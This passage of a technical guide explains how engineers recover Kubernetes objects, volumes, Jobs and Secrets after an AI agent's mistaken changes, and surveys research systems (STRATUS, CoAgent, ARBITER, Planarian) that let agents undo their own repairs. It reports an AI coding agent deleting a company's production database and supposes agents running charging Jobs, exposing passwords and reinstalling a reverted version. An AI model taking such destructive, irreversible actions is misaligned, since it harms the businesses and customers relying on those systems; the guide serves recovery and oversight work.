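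An object with finalizers may still be in the cluster, waiting for cleanup, when the engineer finds the deletion. Kubernetes can't cancel a pending deletion, and removing the finalizers completes it. The engineer has to save the object's content, let the deletion finish so that the name is free, and then create the object again. The new object should include the old finalizers only if the controllers that handle them still exist. Otherwise the next deletion will never finish.

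Deleting a custom resource definition also deletes every custom resource of that type, in every namespace. The API server deletes them internally, so the audit log normally has no separate `delete` event for each one. To undo the change, the engineer has to recreate the definition, wait for the server to accept the type again and then restore each resource from its last logged write. On EKS, the log doesn't contain the bodies of those writes, so it can't be used to restore the resources.

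Even an exact copy of a custom resource may not restore what the resource represented. If deleting a "Database" resource made an operator delete the actual database, recreating the resource would probably create a new, empty database.

### What no API record can restore

The API server stores the request for a storage volume, not the data in it. If Kubernetes created the volume automatically, deleting the storage claim also deletes the data by default. If a Pod is still using the volume, the claim remains until the Pod stops, and an engineer can keep the data by changing the volume's reclaim policy to `Retain` before then. The volume will still refer to the deleted claim's UID, so the engineer has to clear that reference before a new claim can use the volume. Once the storage provider has deleted the volume, the engineer needs a snapshot or backup to restore the data. *Victim of AI agent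 that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a similar incident outside Kubernetes, in which an AI coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS in April 2026 through a cloud API that offered no undo, and the data came back only because the provider was able to recover it.

If the agent started a Job that charged subscribers, deleting the finished Job doesn't refund them, and recreating it from the log could charge them again. An engineer restoring a namespace should leave out completed Jobs unless running them twice is harmless. Emails, payments and calls to other companies' services need a separate correction, such as an apology or a refund, which leaves the original action in the record.

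If the agent printed a Secret in its transcript, restoring the Secret's earlier content does not make the exposed password secret again. If the team has since replaced the password, restoring the old Secret would bring the exposed one back into use. The team has to issue a new password and cancel the old one everywhere it worked.

### Agents that undo their own Kubernetes changes

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs cloud services without human help and undoes its own failed attempts. Separate agents detect the fault, diagnose it, try a repair and undo the repair if necessary. Before each change, STRATUS saves the affected object's state on a stack. It then measures the fault's severity from alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines. If a repair, which can run up to 20 commands, has made the fault more severe, the undo agent restores the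 saved states in reverse order.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity, measured between repairs, never rises above its starting level. The proof assumes that each undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent writes at a time. To support the first assumption, STRATUS blocks commands it can't reverse, such as deleting a namespace, and turns file deletions into moves to a backup volume. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and contact with outside systems make a perfect undo difficult. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In one of their examples, severity doubles from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15, an increase that users of the service would notice.

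STRATUS's lock covers only its own agents, so Jane, the pipeline and an autoscaler could all write to checkout during a repair. Restoring a saved object could then erase their changes. The paper lists the lack of concurrency control as a limitation.

The researchers tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated faults. These are the numbers of problems it solved:

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
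|---|---|---|
| Retry after undoing the failed attempt | 9 | 9 |
| Retry without undoing it | 3 | 9 |
| No retry | 2 | 2 |

On AIOpsLab, most of the benefit of retrying depended on undoing the failed attempt first, but undo made no difference on ITBench. Eight of the ITBench problems went away when STRATUS restarted the failing Pods, because the test software didn't inject the fault into the replacements. Chen and colleagues note that restarting Pods may not fix real faults. The AIOpsLab result is good evidence that failed repairs can interfere with later ones, but it rests on 13 problems and an old model. Current models probably succeed more often at the first attempt, so they may gain less from undoing and retrying.

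CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues tested on the canary problem, lets several agents write at once. Each tool that changes something has one part that saves what an undo will need, one that makes the change and one that reverses it. To reverse `kubectl apply`, for example, CoAgent applies the manifest that the command replaced. If two agents' writes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the later ones and reapplies them in the right order. It also notifies an agent when something the agent has read changes, so the agent can correct its work.

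Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of conflicting tasks, five of them on a single-node Kubernetes cluster, and ran each pair ten times. CoAgent was about 5% less reliable than running the agents one after the other. Without coordination, only 13% of the runs ended correctly. In a separate test on 71 AIOpsLab tasks, CoAgent created 12 tools for making changes, each with a reverse script that could run. That doesn't show the scripts would restore every effect. CoAgent marks emails and payments as unrecoverable and delays them until the agents ahead in the order have finished.

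Its method also requires every change to go through its tools, so it would miss a `kubectl scale` run from Jane's laptop. It deletes the saved data when an agent's session ends successfully, so an engineer who discovers a mistake the next day would have to go back to the audit log.

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) limits the agent much more strictly. The agent can propose only four actions: adding a replica, adjusting CPU, evicting a Pod or rolling back an image. Separate software checks each proposal, and in the experiments every action also needed approval. Before adding a replica or adjusting CPU, ARBITER saves the old replica count and resource requests, and it restores them if Pod readiness drops during a set period. Evictions and image rollbacks have no such monitor. Readiness is also a narrow test, since a version of the checkout service that charged the wrong price could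 stay ready the whole time.

On a four-node cluster, ARBITER's rule-based planner chose to roll back a bad image in all ten runs, five for each of two kinds of fault. Kubernetes' autoscaler either added more copies of the bad image or did nothing. This is useful evidence about choosing an undo, but ARBITER had recorded the image change shortly before the fault appeared, and an investigator may not have such a record.

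*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) undoes an agent's changes across more than one system by combining snapshots of its local files and processes with recorded actions that reverse its changes to remote services. For a database, Planarian saves the original rows in the same transaction that changes them. In tests on system and database administration, Planarian added 1% to 3% to task time. The same approach could suit a Kubernetes tool server, but the server would need a reliable reverse action for each kind of request.

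Guo and colleagues also point out that after an undo, an agent's history still describes changes that no longer exist. Planarian therefore adds a description of the restored state and keeps the record of the failed attempt. The same problem arises when an engineer reverses a change by hand. If fixer's session is still running when checkout returns to version 1.4, the agent may mistake the old version for a new fault and reinstall version 1.5. The engineer should stop the session before undoing the change, or at least tell the agent what happened and why.
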